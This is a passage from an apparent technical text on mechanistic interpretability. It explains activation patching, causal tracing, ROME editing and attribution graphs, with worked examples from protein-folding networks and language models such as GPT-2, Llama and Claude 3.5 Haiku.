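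We would therefore expect refinement in small steps to produce the weak dependence seen in the second half of Llama. The strong dependence in early layers, and its growth during training, could come from a sequence of different computations, refinement in large steps, or layers that partly undo each other's writes. The scores measure how much a later write changes, and all three can produce a large change.

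## Activation patching, worked through on protein-folding networks

Skipping a layer shows how much later layers depend on it. A staged reading also predicts how those later layers would respond if the layer's result were different. Activation patching can test this prediction because the experimenter chooses what replaces the original activations. In a protein-folding network, researchers have used patching to copy internal states from a run on one protein into a run on another, which changed the predicted shape. How to interpret such a result depends on which inputs they pair, how much of the state they copy and how they score the output.

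### The procedure

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) pairs the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in" (answer "Paris") with "The Colosseum is in" (answer "Rome"). An experiment on such a pair has five steps.

1. Choose two inputs that differ in one respect and lead to different outputs. They should have the same number of tokens, so that positions match.
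2. Run the network on the donor input and save its activations.
3. Run it on the recipient input and record the output.
4. Run the recipient again, but overwrite the activation at one site with the donor's. The site might be the output of one MLP at one position. Let all later layers run as usual.
5. Score how far the output has moved toward the donor's, then repeat for other sites.

If the donor run shows the behavior of interest, researchers call it the clean run and the recipient run the corrupted one. The usual score is

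$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}},$$

where each term is some measure of the output, such as the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". If this difference is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 2.5 after the patch, the recovery is (2.5 + 2)/(4 + 2) = 0.75.

Recovery can be negative or greater than 1, and the recoveries at different sites don't add up to 1. If layer 10 passes a result to layer 20, and only layer 20 affects the answer, patching either layer's write can give a recovery of 1.

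The choice of inputs determines what the experiment can find. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) note in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that pairing a prompt about the Colosseum with one about the Louvre finds components that handle the landmark, while pairing an English prompt with its Italian translation finds components that handle the language. A component that does the same thing on both inputs has the same activation in both runs, so patching it changes nothing, even if it is essential.

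A sweep over every site can require thousands of runs. Attribution patching is a faster approximation that multiplies the difference between the two activations by the gradient of the output. It fails when the response isn't close to linear. For example, a neuron that is switched off can have a gradient of zero even though a real patch would switch it on. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) therefore judges the approximation against actual patching.

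### Restoring and corrupting

Copying clean activations into the corrupted run tests whether they are enough to restore the behavior, while copying corrupted activations into the clean run tests whether the network needs the clean ones to produce the behavior. The two tests can give different results, for example when an output depends on two components and the inputs differ in both.

| How the output depends on A and B | Restore A alone | Corrupt A alone |
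|---|---|---|
| It needs both | No effect | Behavior lost |
| Either is enough | Behavior restored | No effect |

As the table shows, when the output needs both components, patching A alone can restore nothing even though A carries half of the necessary information. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these methods for non-experts, therefore goes too far when it states that if a patch leaves the output unchanged, the relevant information was elsewhere.

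Heimersheim and Nanda use an invented network to illustrate a related problem. The network completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words to produce the answer. The corrupted prompt consists of two random words. Restoring the head's output doesn't bring back "Prize", because "Peace" is still missing, but restoring the neuron's activation does. The neuron's clean activation already includes the information the head copied, so a successful late patch shows that the necessary information has arrived by that layer, but doesn't show that the layer computed it.

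### Following a single connection

An ordinary patch affects everything that comes after it. Suppose that in one network, A influences the output only through B. In another, A influences the output directly, and B also reads A and amplifies the effect. Patching either A or B changes the output in both networks.

Path patching can distinguish the two networks because it sends the change in A to only one chosen component, while everything else receives the original activation. If the change passes only through the direct connection from A to the output, the output stays the same in the first network and changes in the second. A staged reading includes claims about such connections, so path patching tests it more closely than a map of important layers does.

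Zhang and Nanda found that ordinary patching can miss important components. They studied sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where GPT-2 small should answer "Mary". Earlier work had identified the attention heads involved, including three that copy the right name to the output. When Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John" and patched one head at a time, they found at most one of the three. When they changed the first two names instead, they found all three in most versions of the experiment, because these heads copy the names themselves.

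### Noise, swaps and scores

Instead of using a second prompt, researchers can add random noise to the embeddings of the important words. Noise removes the information, but it can also disrupt the layers that should process it. In clean runs, the three heads that copy the name gave the correct name an average attention weight of 0.58. Swapping one name for another preserved this pattern with the names' roles reversed, but noise split the heads' attention, with 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. Restoring the heads that direct these three heads gave a recovery of 1.04 after a swap and 0.49 after noise. Zhang and Nanda recommend swaps wherever possible.

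They also prefer logit differences to probabilities. Adding 2 to the logit of an answer multiplies its odds by about 7.4, which can raise its probability from 0.1% to 0.7% or from 50% to 88%, so the same write can look negligible or decisive. Probability can also hide components that work against the right answer. After the swap, the probability of the original answer averaged 0.03, so no patch could lower that average by more than 0.03. When Zhang and Nanda used probability, they therefore missed one head that suppresses the correct name, but they detected it with the logit difference.

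A patch can raise the logit difference simply by damaging the network. In the Eiffel Tower example, damage that made "Paris" and "Rome" equally likely would move the difference from −2 to 0. This would give a recovery of 2/6, or about 0.33, even if the patch supplied no information about Paris. Checking each logit separately would reveal this.

Patching several neighboring layers at once can exaggerate how concentrated an effect is. In GPT-2 XL, patching 3, 5 and 10 MLP layers together produced peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the sum of the single-layer effects. A peak from such an experiment is therefore an effect of the whole window of layers.

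### When a patch creates an unnatural state

A partial patch mixes activations from two inputs and can create a state that neither input would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose all natural states lie within distance 1 of the origin. Copying the first number of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is √2 ≈ 1.41 from the origin. This is harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers. But the unusual state could activate a route that the network doesn't normally use, which might happen to produce the expected answer.

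Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, created such routes deliberately. They added units to four language models that stayed at zero on every test prompt, so the models' normal behavior didn't change. They then intervened in several ways, including ordinary patches, and checked which successes disappeared when they turned the added units off. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", the distance between the altered state and its nearest natural neighbor was worse than guessing at identifying these false successes. A state can therefore look fairly natural where the experimenter changes it and still have unnatural effects later in the network.

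Their better test limits later neurons to the ranges they have in normal runs and checks whether the intervention still produces the same answer. It worked well when the hidden route pushed individual neurons outside those ranges, but much less reliably when only the combination of values was unusual. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their normal range. The figure was about 30% in Qwen2.5-7B on one task, but only for a method that searched for directions outside those the model mainly uses. False successes therefore seem a more serious concern for optimized interventions than for ordinary patches, though the test can miss some of them.

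*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, recommends combining patching with ablation, path patching, tests on new inputs, and control patches from unrelated states. These checks matter most when the patched site is large.

### Why replacing the whole state locates nothing

In a single-stream network, copying the donor's complete state at every position after any layer reproduces the donor's output, so the recovery is 1 for every layer. The copied state contains the result of everything computed so far, so the recovery is the same whether the computation happens in one layer or is spread evenly over fifty.

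Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, ran this experiment on TabPFN-2.5, an 18-layer transformer that predicts a value for one row of a table from other rows with known values. One of their artificial tables had columns $a$, $b$ and $c$, and the target was $y = ab + c$. Replacing the whole state gave about 100% recovery at every layer. The architecture guarantees this result, so although the researchers call it consistent with a highly distributed representation, it confirms only that the patching code works.

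Smaller patches were more informative. The researchers corrupted $b$ and then restored the attention output at a single position. Restoring it at the position that holds $b$ gave more than 100% recovery in the first five layers. Restoring it at the position that holds the prediction gave almost no recovery in the early layers and about 100% in the last layer. So information about $b$ moves from the position that holds $b$ to the one that holds the prediction.

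The results for single attention heads were less clear. Restoring one of the three heads had its largest effect at layer 6, counting from 0, but ablating the same head did the most damage at layer 0. A head's output can be necessary at one depth and most effective at restoring the answer at another, so neither peak alone identifies where the head contributes to the computation.

The recovery formula can break down, as it did on another table, whose target was the square of the sum of 50 columns. Replacing 25 columns with random values raised some predictions and lowered others, so the average gap between the clean and corrupted runs was only about −0.05. Shifting ten columns by 3 instead gave a gap of −1.81. A patch that moves the average by −0.02 would score 40% with random replacement and about 1% with the shift. Gupta and colleagues found that the large scores from random replacement changed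 with the random seed, and discarded them.

### Two representations of a protein

A protein is a chain of amino acids, also called residues, that folds into a three-dimensional shape. Part of the chain may coil into a helix or form a hairpin, in which two straighter strands run side by side in opposite directions, joined by a short loop. To predict a hairpin, a network has to combine information about residues that are some distance apart in the chain.

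In *Two Stages of Folding*, Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) studied how three networks make this choice. ESMFold begins with a language model trained on protein sequences. OpenFold is a reimplementation of AlphaFold 2, the network whose intermediate structures look like successive steps in folding. Boltz-1 follows the design of the later AlphaFold 3. In all three, a trunk of about 48 blocks prepares the information that a final module turns into coordinates.

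The trunk keeps two representations. The sequence representation has one vector $s_i$ for each residue, and the pair representation has one vector $z_{ij}$ for each pair of residues. A protein with 200 residues therefore has 200 sequence vectors and 40,000 pair vectors. To send information from the sequence to the pairs, an ESMFold block computes

$$\phi_{ij} = [\,u_i \odot v_j\,;\; u_i - v_j\,],$$

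where $u_i$ and $v_j$ are linear functions of $s_i$ and $s_j$, and $\odot$ multiplies them entry by entry. A learned projection of $\phi_{ij}$ then updates $z_{ij}$. Information also goes the other way, because $z_{ij}$ raises or lowers the attention that residue $i$ gives to residue $j$.

ESMFold and OpenFold have both connections in every block. Boltz-1 sends information from sequence to pairs only in an opening module, which Lu and colleagues number as blocks 0 to 3.

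### Putting a hairpin where a helix was

Lu and colleagues chose 100 mostly helical proteins and 100 proteins with hairpins as recipients. The donor regions came from other proteins and had the opposite shape. The researchers aligned each donor region with 15 to 20 residues of the recipient and ran about 10,000 patching experiments. They then used a standard program to check whether the patched region had the donor's shape.

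They first replaced both representations of the region in all 48 blocks, which worked in about 40% of cases. Unlike a patch of the whole state, this patch could fail, because the rest of the protein kept its own states, which could conflict with the new region. In ESMFold, patching the trunk produced hairpins more often than replacing the amino acids in the input did. The copied states evidently contain more than the residues' identities, perhaps including the donor protein's wider context.

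Next they patched one representation in one block at a time. Sequence patches worked in early blocks, while pair patches worked in later blocks of ESMFold and OpenFold and over most of the trunk in Boltz-1. The table gives the results after they discarded implausible structures. To test plausibility, they used a separate program to design new amino-acid sequences for each predicted structure, and kept the structure only if at least one of those sequences folded back into roughly the same shape.

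| Network | Blocks where sequence patches worked | Highest success | Blocks where pair patches worked | Highest success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESMFold | 0 to 6 | 35% | 19 to 42 | 22% |
| OpenFold | 0 to 7 | 34% | 18 to 43 | 24% |
| Boltz-1 | 0 to 3 | 7% | 3 to 47 | 33% |

A natural reading is that the early blocks transfer information about the amino acids into the pair representation, and the later blocks use it to work out the geometry. Part of that order follows from the design. ESMFold's pair representation starts with only the residues' positions in the chain, so anything specific to the protein has to come from the sequence representation. The design doesn't determine how long the transfer takes, since every block can send more information to the pair representation.

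The patches also worked for larger structures. In one test, the donor had two segments that touched despite being far apart in the chain (a median of 132 residues), while the recipient's corresponding segments did not touch. Pair patches brought the recipient's segments into contact in 46% of cases in ESMFold, 52% in OpenFold and 73% in Boltz-1. Random changes of the same size did so in 6 to 9% of cases and tended to shrink the whole protein. Patches from donors whose segments didn't touch never produced a contact and pushed the segments further apart. This last comparison is especially useful because both patches came from real proteins and the outcome followed the donor's geometry.

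### Blocking the route from sequence to pairs

To find out how an early sequence patch takes effect, Lu and colleagues tracked the pair representation with the score

$$\alpha = \frac{\langle z_{\text{patched}} - z_{\text{recipient}},\; z_{\text{donor}} - z_{\text{recipient}} \rangle}{\lVert z_{\text{donor}} - z_{\text{recipient}} \rVert^2}.$$

α is 0 if the patched state matches the recipient along the line between the recipient and donor states, and 1 if it matches the donor. It does not measure differences in any other direction. If the recipient is at (0, 0), the donor at (4, 0) and the patched state at (3, 5), α is 12/16 = 0.75, although the patched state is farther from the donor than the recipient is.

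After a sequence patch at block 0 of ESMFold, the pair representation moved toward the donor within about ten blocks and then changed little. When the researchers froze the sequence-to-pair connection in blocks 0 to 10, the shift didn't happen. This is unsurprising during those blocks, because the connection is the only direct route from the sequence to the pairs. But the shift didn't appear in later blocks either, where the connection was active again, so the early blocks matter for this transfer.

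For more direct evidence, the researchers applied the same patch, removed the connection from sequence to pairs in 15 consecutive blocks at a time, and checked the predicted shape for hairpins. Hairpins almost disappeared when the removal started in blocks 0 to 7, and returned fully when it started after block 12. Removing the connection from pairs to sequence had little effect in the early blocks. These results show that the patch acts through the pair representation, which the timing of successful patches could not show by itself. OpenFold and Boltz-1 gave similar results, with the critical stage in Boltz-1 confined to its opening module.

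### Changing charge

Patching a whole region doesn't reveal which information matters. Lu and colleagues proposed electric charge, since opposite charges on facing strands can stabilize a hairpin. They averaged the sequence vectors of positively charged residues, subtracted the average for negatively charged ones, and scaled the result to length 1. This gave a direction $v$. In a region with two helices joined by a loop, they then changed the states to

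$$s_i' = s_i + 3\sigma v \quad \text{and} \quad s_j' = s_j - 3\sigma v$$

for residues $i$ in one helix and $j$ in the other, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation along $v$. The amino acids in the input stayed the same.

Applying this over a window of early blocks produced hairpins in up to 20% of cases in ESMFold and OpenFold and 8% in Boltz-1. Random directions with matching size and variance had a median peak of at most 0.2%. When the researchers gave both strands of existing hairpins the same charge in the early blocks of ESMFold, the strands moved about 10 ångströms farther apart on average. In tests on small proteins, the distance changed smoothly as the researchers increased the strength of the intervention.

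The strongest part of this evidence is that the effect depends on the sign of the charges. A disruptive change might break a hairpin, but it wouldn't be expected to pull segments with opposite charges together and push segments with like charges apart. The direction may still include other properties that correlate with charge, as Lu and colleagues acknowledge. The intervention also damaged some structures. In ESMFold, only 72% of the charge-steered outputs had an unbroken chain, so some of the altered states were probably unlike any that occur in a normal run.

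In later blocks, the researchers used a probe to find a direction in the pair representation that corresponds to distance. Moving the representations of pairs along this direction to bring the two segments closer produced hairpins in about 16 to 18% of cases, mostly in the middle and late blocks. In the reverse test, the targeted distances increased by an average of 10.86 ångströms, compared with 0.20 for a matched random direction.

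Together, these experiments show that the networks respond to charge early and to distance later, but they don't fully establish the link between the two. Lu and colleagues changed charge in the sequence representation, so they didn't directly test whether later blocks calculate distances from a charge signal stored in the pair representation.

### How sharply the stages divide

The main single-block results cover only the roughly 4,000 cases where patching all 48 blocks had worked. This selection could make the method look more reliable than it is. Including all cases lowered the peak for early sequence patches in ESMFold from 40.0% to 36.8%, and the peak for late pair patches from 25.0% to 15.1%. The order of the two peaks did not change, but the selection had favored pair patches more.

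The figures also imply something less obvious. If the selected cases make up 40% of all pairs, and the peaks fall at about the same blocks, sequence patches worked in roughly

$$\frac{36.8 - 0.4 \times 40.0}{0.6} \approx 35\%$$

of the cases where the full patch had failed. The full patch is therefore not an upper limit on what a smaller patch can do. Holding a region fixed through every block may prevent it from adjusting to its surroundings.

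Boltz-1's computation is harder to divide into an early and a late stage. Its pair patches worked from block 3 to block 47 after filtering, and its sequence patches rarely worked. This is probably because Boltz-1 has no sequence-to-pair updates after its opening module, so a donor's pair state can persist once patched in. In ESMFold and OpenFold, later sequence-to-pair updates can overwrite that state if it is patched in too early.

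This suggests that the late start of successful pair patches in the other networks partly reflects when a copied state can persist through the remaining blocks, rather than when the network computes geometry. For one protein, ESMFold predicted the structure correctly and OpenFold did not. Copying ESMFold's pair state into OpenFold, after converting it to OpenFold's format, did almost nothing at blocks 0 to 24, but at block 28 it raised the agreement with the true distances from 0.52 without a patch to 0.98. ESMFold's state also contained good geometry at some or all of the earlier blocks, but OpenFold's remaining blocks may have replaced it.

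The end of the window also depends on which residue pairs the patch covers. The standard pair patch covered only pairs with both residues inside the region. When Lu and colleagues included pairs with one residue outside it, patches to ESMFold worked up to the last block. The narrower patch works only if some blocks remain to fit the new shape into the rest of the protein.

These results are good evidence that the network first transfers information from the sequence representation to the pair representation, then works on the pair representation. They are weaker evidence that the later blocks carry out a series of distinct steps. Those blocks could all be refining one estimate of the distances, and patching the pair representation at any of them would still move the final structure toward the donor's.

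### Features in ESMFold's trunk

*Structure, Not Sequence* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) examined ESMFold with sparse autoencoders, the method Gorton used to find the missing curve detectors. The researchers trained autoencoders on the sequence and pair representations at blocks 0, 12, 24, 36 and 47, and had a language model label each feature. Of the features they could classify as mainly about sequence or geometry, 91% in the pair representation were about geometry, compared with 57% in the sequence representation. The pair features remained mostly geometric when the researchers changed the question they asked the labeling model.

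This agrees with Lu and colleagues about what the two representations contain, but divides the computation by representation more than by depth. The timing is less clear. A probe on the pair features predicted distances nearly as well at block 24 ($R^2$ = 0.64) as at block 47 ($R^2$ = 0.69). Much of the geometry is therefore readable halfway through the trunk, which is consistent with the later blocks mostly refining it. The five sampled blocks are also too far apart to show the early transfer, most of which happens between blocks 0 and 12.

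Liu and colleagues then used gradients to estimate how strongly features affect later ones. About a third of the estimated influence on pair features came from the sequence representation, while only about 6% of the influence on sequence features came from the pair representation. Lu and colleagues had found that pair-to-sequence updates were largest in late blocks. The two results don't conflict, because Lu and colleagues scaled each connection by its own size, and a connection that is weak throughout can still be at its strongest in late blocks.

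To check these estimates, Liu and colleagues ablated a feature during a run and measured the change in a later feature. They compared this with the effect of a control change that had the same size and was equally aligned with the direction the later feature responds to. The ablation had 1.42 times the control's effect in the sequence representation and 1.64 times in the pair representation. Against a control that matched only the size, the ratios were 56.6 and 31.7.

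Most of the apparent advantage over the looser control therefore came from choosing a relevant direction. That could also account for most of the large gap between charge and random directions in the steering experiments, where the controls matched size and variance but not alignment with the directions later blocks use. It is harder to explain in this way why equal and opposite charges had opposite effects.

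## Factual recall and two-step questions in language models

Researchers have proposed that language models recall facts in two stages, much as folding networks move information about amino acids into the pair representation before they settle on a shape. To continue "The Space Needle is in downtown", a model has to combine a subject (the Space Needle) with a relation (being in a city) and produce an attribute (Seattle). In this account, MLPs in the early and middle layers add facts about the subject to the state at the subject's last token. Attention in later layers then carries the attribute that fits the relation to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the next word.

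Intervention experiments support this order in the GPT models that researchers studied first. Questions that chain two facts test the reading of layers as steps more directly, because the model may have to find an intermediate answer that isn't in the prompt.

### Tracing a fact through GPT-2

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing, a form of activation patching that uses noise. It requires running the model three times for each fact.

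1. Run the model on the prompt, and record every state and the probability of the right answer.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the embeddings of the subject's tokens. The noise has three times the standard deviation of the embeddings themselves, and the model usually gets the answer wrong.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore the original state at one position after one layer and let the later layers run as usual.

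The effect of a state is the probability of the right answer in the third run minus its probability in the second. Over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the noise lowered the probability by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring only the state at the subject's last token after layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points. States in late layers at the end of the prompt also had large effects, as expected, because the model computes its prediction from them.

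At the subject's last token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Meng and colleagues then restored a state at that token while holding the MLPs there to their outputs from the noisy run. Restoring states from the lowest layers no longer had an effect, but restoring states from higher layers kept most of its effect. Holding attention fixed instead did not produce this pattern. The experiment shows that the early states affect the answer through the middle MLPs, which makes it better evidence for a link between steps than a map of important layers.

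Meng and colleagues infer that each middle-layer MLP detects the subject and adds memorized properties of it, and that attention in later layers copies the accumulated result. They also conjecture that any of the middle MLPs could store any fact equally well. On this view, the middle MLPs act before the later attention, but they add to a shared total and don't build on one another.

To test the idea, they developed an editing method called ROME. It treats the second weight matrix $W$ of an MLP as a lookup table in which a vector $k$ for the subject retrieves a vector $v$ with its properties. To make $k$ retrieve a new vector $v_*$, ROME changes the matrix to

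$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk)\,(C^{-1}k)^\top}{(C^{-1}k)^\top k},$$

where $C$ summarizes the vectors that ordinary text produces and keeps the disturbance to other entries small. Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k$ gives exactly $v_*$. On a standard set of 10,000 edits, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer 99.8% of the time.

### Blocking attention to the subject

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, asked when information reaches the end of the prompt. They studied two models, the same size of GPT-2 and the 28-layer GPT-J, using about 1,200 prompts that each model answered correctly. They blocked that information by stopping the last position from attending to the subject in a window of nine layers (five in GPT-J).

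Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other words reduced it by 35 to 45%, with the effect peaking in earlier layers. Information about the relation therefore arrives before information about the subject, and this order held when the subject came later in the sentence. Some information may cross before the blocked window, which would hide a real route but would not produce false evidence of one.

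Geva and colleagues applied the logit lens at the subject's last token to find out what the state there contains, and took the top 50 tokens. For "Iron Man" these included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". They then measured what share of the 50, leaving out common words, appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. The share rose with depth to nearly 50%. Deleting the writes of ten early MLPs at that position cut the share at layer 40 of GPT-2 by about 88%, while deleting attention writes cut it by less than 30%.

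In 68.2% of prompts, some attention layer wrote a vector at the last position whose top token was the model's answer. The answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's own state, so attention selects the attribute rather than simply copying the most prominent word. When Geva and colleagues gave the later attention layers an early version of the subject's state, such extraction became up to 50% less frequent.

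That last experiment matters most for a staged reading because it shows that the later step needs what the earlier layers add. It doesn't show that adding different facts would change the answer to match. The roles of the attention and MLP sublayers are also less distinct than the summary suggests. In 30.2% of the extractions in GPT-2, the weights of some attention head already linked a token of the subject to the attribute, so part of the fact may be stored in attention. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that in Qwen-based models, early attention contributes more than the MLPs at the subject's last token. That token may matter in many models, but the type of sublayer that contributes most there varies between them.

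### Where a fact is and where to edit it

If causal tracing finds the layer that stores a fact, an edit should work best at that layer. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this on 652 facts in GPT-J in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*. They measured how much a ROME edit raised the probability of a chosen false answer, as a share of the possible increase. They then compared this with the tracing effect for the same fact at the same layer.

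At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer to edit explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, which leaves little variation to explain. They also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or reinforcing a fact. In those tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. That left much more for tracing to explain, but tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

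Hase and colleagues suggest that tracing measures which layers carry the information in a normal run, while editing tests which layers can be changed to alter the output. Suppose layers 5 to 8 together add 6 to the score of "Seattle". Editing layer 12 to add 10 to the score of "Paris" will change the answer, even though layer 12 took no part in recalling the fact.

This reply seems right, and it leaves the tracing results intact. But it weakens the argument from ROME, because an edit that works almost anywhere can't confirm that the fact was in the edited layer. Meng and colleagues' conjecture that many layers *could* store a fact still stands. Hase and colleagues find it surprising that an edit can override several other layers, given how much later layers depend on earlier ones. Lad and colleagues found that language models often kept working after neighboring middle layers were swapped,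 which makes this less surprising.

### Does the model recall the bridge?

To complete "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", a person would first think of Stevie Wonder. Researchers call this intermediate answer the bridge entity. A model might also find the bridge entity first, or it might have memorized the final answer from similar text. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) built 45,595 such prompts of 52 types and tested three sizes of Llama 2 on them.

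They first compared each prompt with an altered version about something else, such as the song "Thriller" instead of "Superstition". They used the logit lens to read the log-probability $R(h)$ of the first token of "Stevie Wonder" from the state $h$ at the end of the phrase "the singer of 'Superstition'". At the best layer, $R(h)$ was higher for the original prompt than for the altered one in 71% of cases in the 7B model and 78% in the 70B model, compared with 50% expected by chance.

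They then tested whether the model uses the bridge, by nudging the state in the direction that raises $R$ fastest:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\nabla_h R(h).$$

If the model uses the bridge, its output should move toward its output for the direct prompt "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". With a very small nudge, this happened in at most 64% of cases in the 7B model and 61% in the 70B model. Larger models were therefore better at recalling the bridge but no better at using it. The test measures only the direction of the change, not its size.

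Both tests succeeded together in up to 46% of cases in the 7B model. If the tests were unrelated, their separate peak rates of 71% and 64% would lead to both succeeding in about 45% of cases (0.71 × 0.64). This comparison is rough because the peaks fall at different layers, but it gives no sign that the model uses the bridge more on prompts where it recalls the bridge. Yang and colleagues compare the 46% with 25%, the rate for two coin flips, which is a low standard given the separate rates.

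Success rates also varied widely between types of prompt. When the prompt asked for a country's national anthem and identified the country by its president, both tests succeeded in 66 to 82% of cases across all three models. The models may therefore compute the answer in two steps for some kinds of fact and hardly do so for others.

### Copying a later state back

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) looked for the layers where a model carries out each step. In their example, "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", the bridge is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. They discarded prompts that a model could still answer with part removed, as in "The spouse of Imagine is". For each of six models, they then compared the prompts it answered correctly with those it got wrong despite answering correctly about each fact separately.

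They read states with Patchscopes, which copies a state into another prompt and lets the model continue. The other prompt lists names with short descriptions. If the continuation names John Lennon, they count the state as encoding John Lennon. For the correctly answered prompts, the table gives the first layer where each entity appeared, averaged over the cases in which it appeared.

| Model | Layers in model | Bridge, at "Imagine" | Bridge, at last token | Answer, at last token |
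|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 15.3 | 16.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 18.2 | 16.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 14.3 | 13.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 35.2 | 30.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 11.4 | 14.1 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 12.2 | 13.5 |

In every model, the bridge appears at "Imagine" before the answer appears at the last token. Biran and colleagues conclude that early layers find the bridge and later layers use it to find the answer. At the last token, however, the bridge appears after the answer in three of the six models. If later layers use the bridge there, it may be in a form that Patchscopes doesn't detect, or attention may carry over information other than the bridge's name.

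Patchscopes can also make it look as if the model identifies an entity at an earlier layer than it does. It passes the copied state through further layers of the same model, and those layers may do the lookup. A state that contains only "performer of Imagine" could then be decoded as "John Lennon", although the original run had not yet retrieved the name by that layer.

Biran and colleagues suspected that the model failed on some prompts because it computed the bridge too late, after the layers that retrieve John Lennon's spouse. In their main intervention, they copied the state at one token from a later layer into an earlier layer of a second run on the same prompt. This "back-patching" lets the earlier layers process the later layer's result. It produced the right answer for 32 to 66% of the failed prompts, depending on the model and the token.

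In those rates, a prompt counts as fixed if patching between any pair of layers produces the correct answer. A 32-layer model has 496 such pairs. If each patch had a 0.1% chance of producing the answer by accident, independently of the others, about 39% of prompts would count as fixed. Real patches are far from independent, so this estimate is too high, but the experiment still needs a control, such as copying back states from unrelated prompts.

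The pattern of successful patches is more convincing evidence than the success rate. At the last token, patches worked mostly from upper layers into lower ones, which is where they should help a model that had run out of layers. Patches into the highest layers almost never worked. This supports the idea that some failures occur because too few layers remain, though an extra pass could also help a model that was gradually refining its answer.

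### From Dallas to Austin

Replacing the bridge with another tests the link between the two steps more directly. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic production model, with the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is".

They first built a replacement model that is easier to read. As Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues explain in *Circuit Tracing*, it substitutes a component called a cross-layer transcoder for the MLPs. The transcoder has 30 million features, most of them inactive on any given prompt, and each feature can contribute to the output of several MLPs. If $z_k$ lists the features that read the state at layer $k$, the imitation of the MLP output at layer $\ell$ is

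$$\hat m_\ell = \sum_{k \le \ell} D_{k \to \ell}\, z_k,$$

where the matrices $D_{k\to\ell}$ come from training. An attribution graph shows which features were active on one prompt and how strongly each influenced the others. The researchers removed the weaker connections and grouped related features by hand.

In the graph for this prompt, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which then promoted "Austin" together with features for capitals. To check this in Haiku itself, the researchers suppressed one group of features at a time. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left the features for saying a capital mostly unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. When the researchers suppressed the features for saying a capital, the model gave answers that weren't capitals.

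They then suppressed the Texas features and activated California features, found using a matching prompt about Oakland. Haiku answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence for a two-step computation, because such a computation would give this answer and a general disruption would be unlikely to. Replacements that were not US states sometimes needed stronger activation, perhaps because they fit the prompt less well.

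The graph also contains direct connections from Dallas to Austin, and Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the two-step route exists alongside a shortcut. We can't tell from the swap alone how much each route contributes. For example, the Texas features might add 4 to the score of "Austin" and the direct route 2. Replacing Texas with California removes the 4 from "Austin" and adds, say, 4 to "Sacramento". "Sacramento" then wins by 4 to 2, even though a third of the original support for "Austin" came from the direct route.

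The replacement model limits what the graph can establish. It takes its attention patterns from Haiku without explaining them, and it corrects the differences between its activations and Haiku's with error terms that nobody can interpret. Lindsey and colleagues found a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter. Their interventions also fix activations up to a chosen layer, which guarantees some agreement with the graph. They therefore rely most on changes in Haiku's output, as in the California swap.

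Each graph also covers a single prompt. A joint report on replications in smaller open models, introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, compares the graphs to execution traces. A graph can show how a model got from Dallas to Austin without showing how it answers questions about capitals in general.

### Why "Texas" isn't a layer

The Texas step does not necessarily occur at a single depth, because "Texas" in the simplified graph is a group of features that may read the state at different layers. Each feature can affect the output of many later MLPs. Residual addition also allows connections to skip layers. In extreme cases, Lindsey and colleagues found first-layer features that influenced the output directly. Two neighboring boxes in a graph can therefore represent computations many layers apart, and the features in two successive boxes can overlap in depth.

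The steps can still follow a rough order across layers. *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) compared circuits for the Dallas and Oakland prompts. Features that carried over from one to the other had an average layer of 6.3, while those that promoted a particular output word had an average layer of 16.4. These averages show where each kind of feature tends to lie, but they don't show that each step has its own layer.

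The transcoder can also misrepresent the number of steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this with a hand-built network that checks whether $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ differs from $d$, where each input is 1 or −1. The network's first layer makes the comparisons,

$$e = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1),$$

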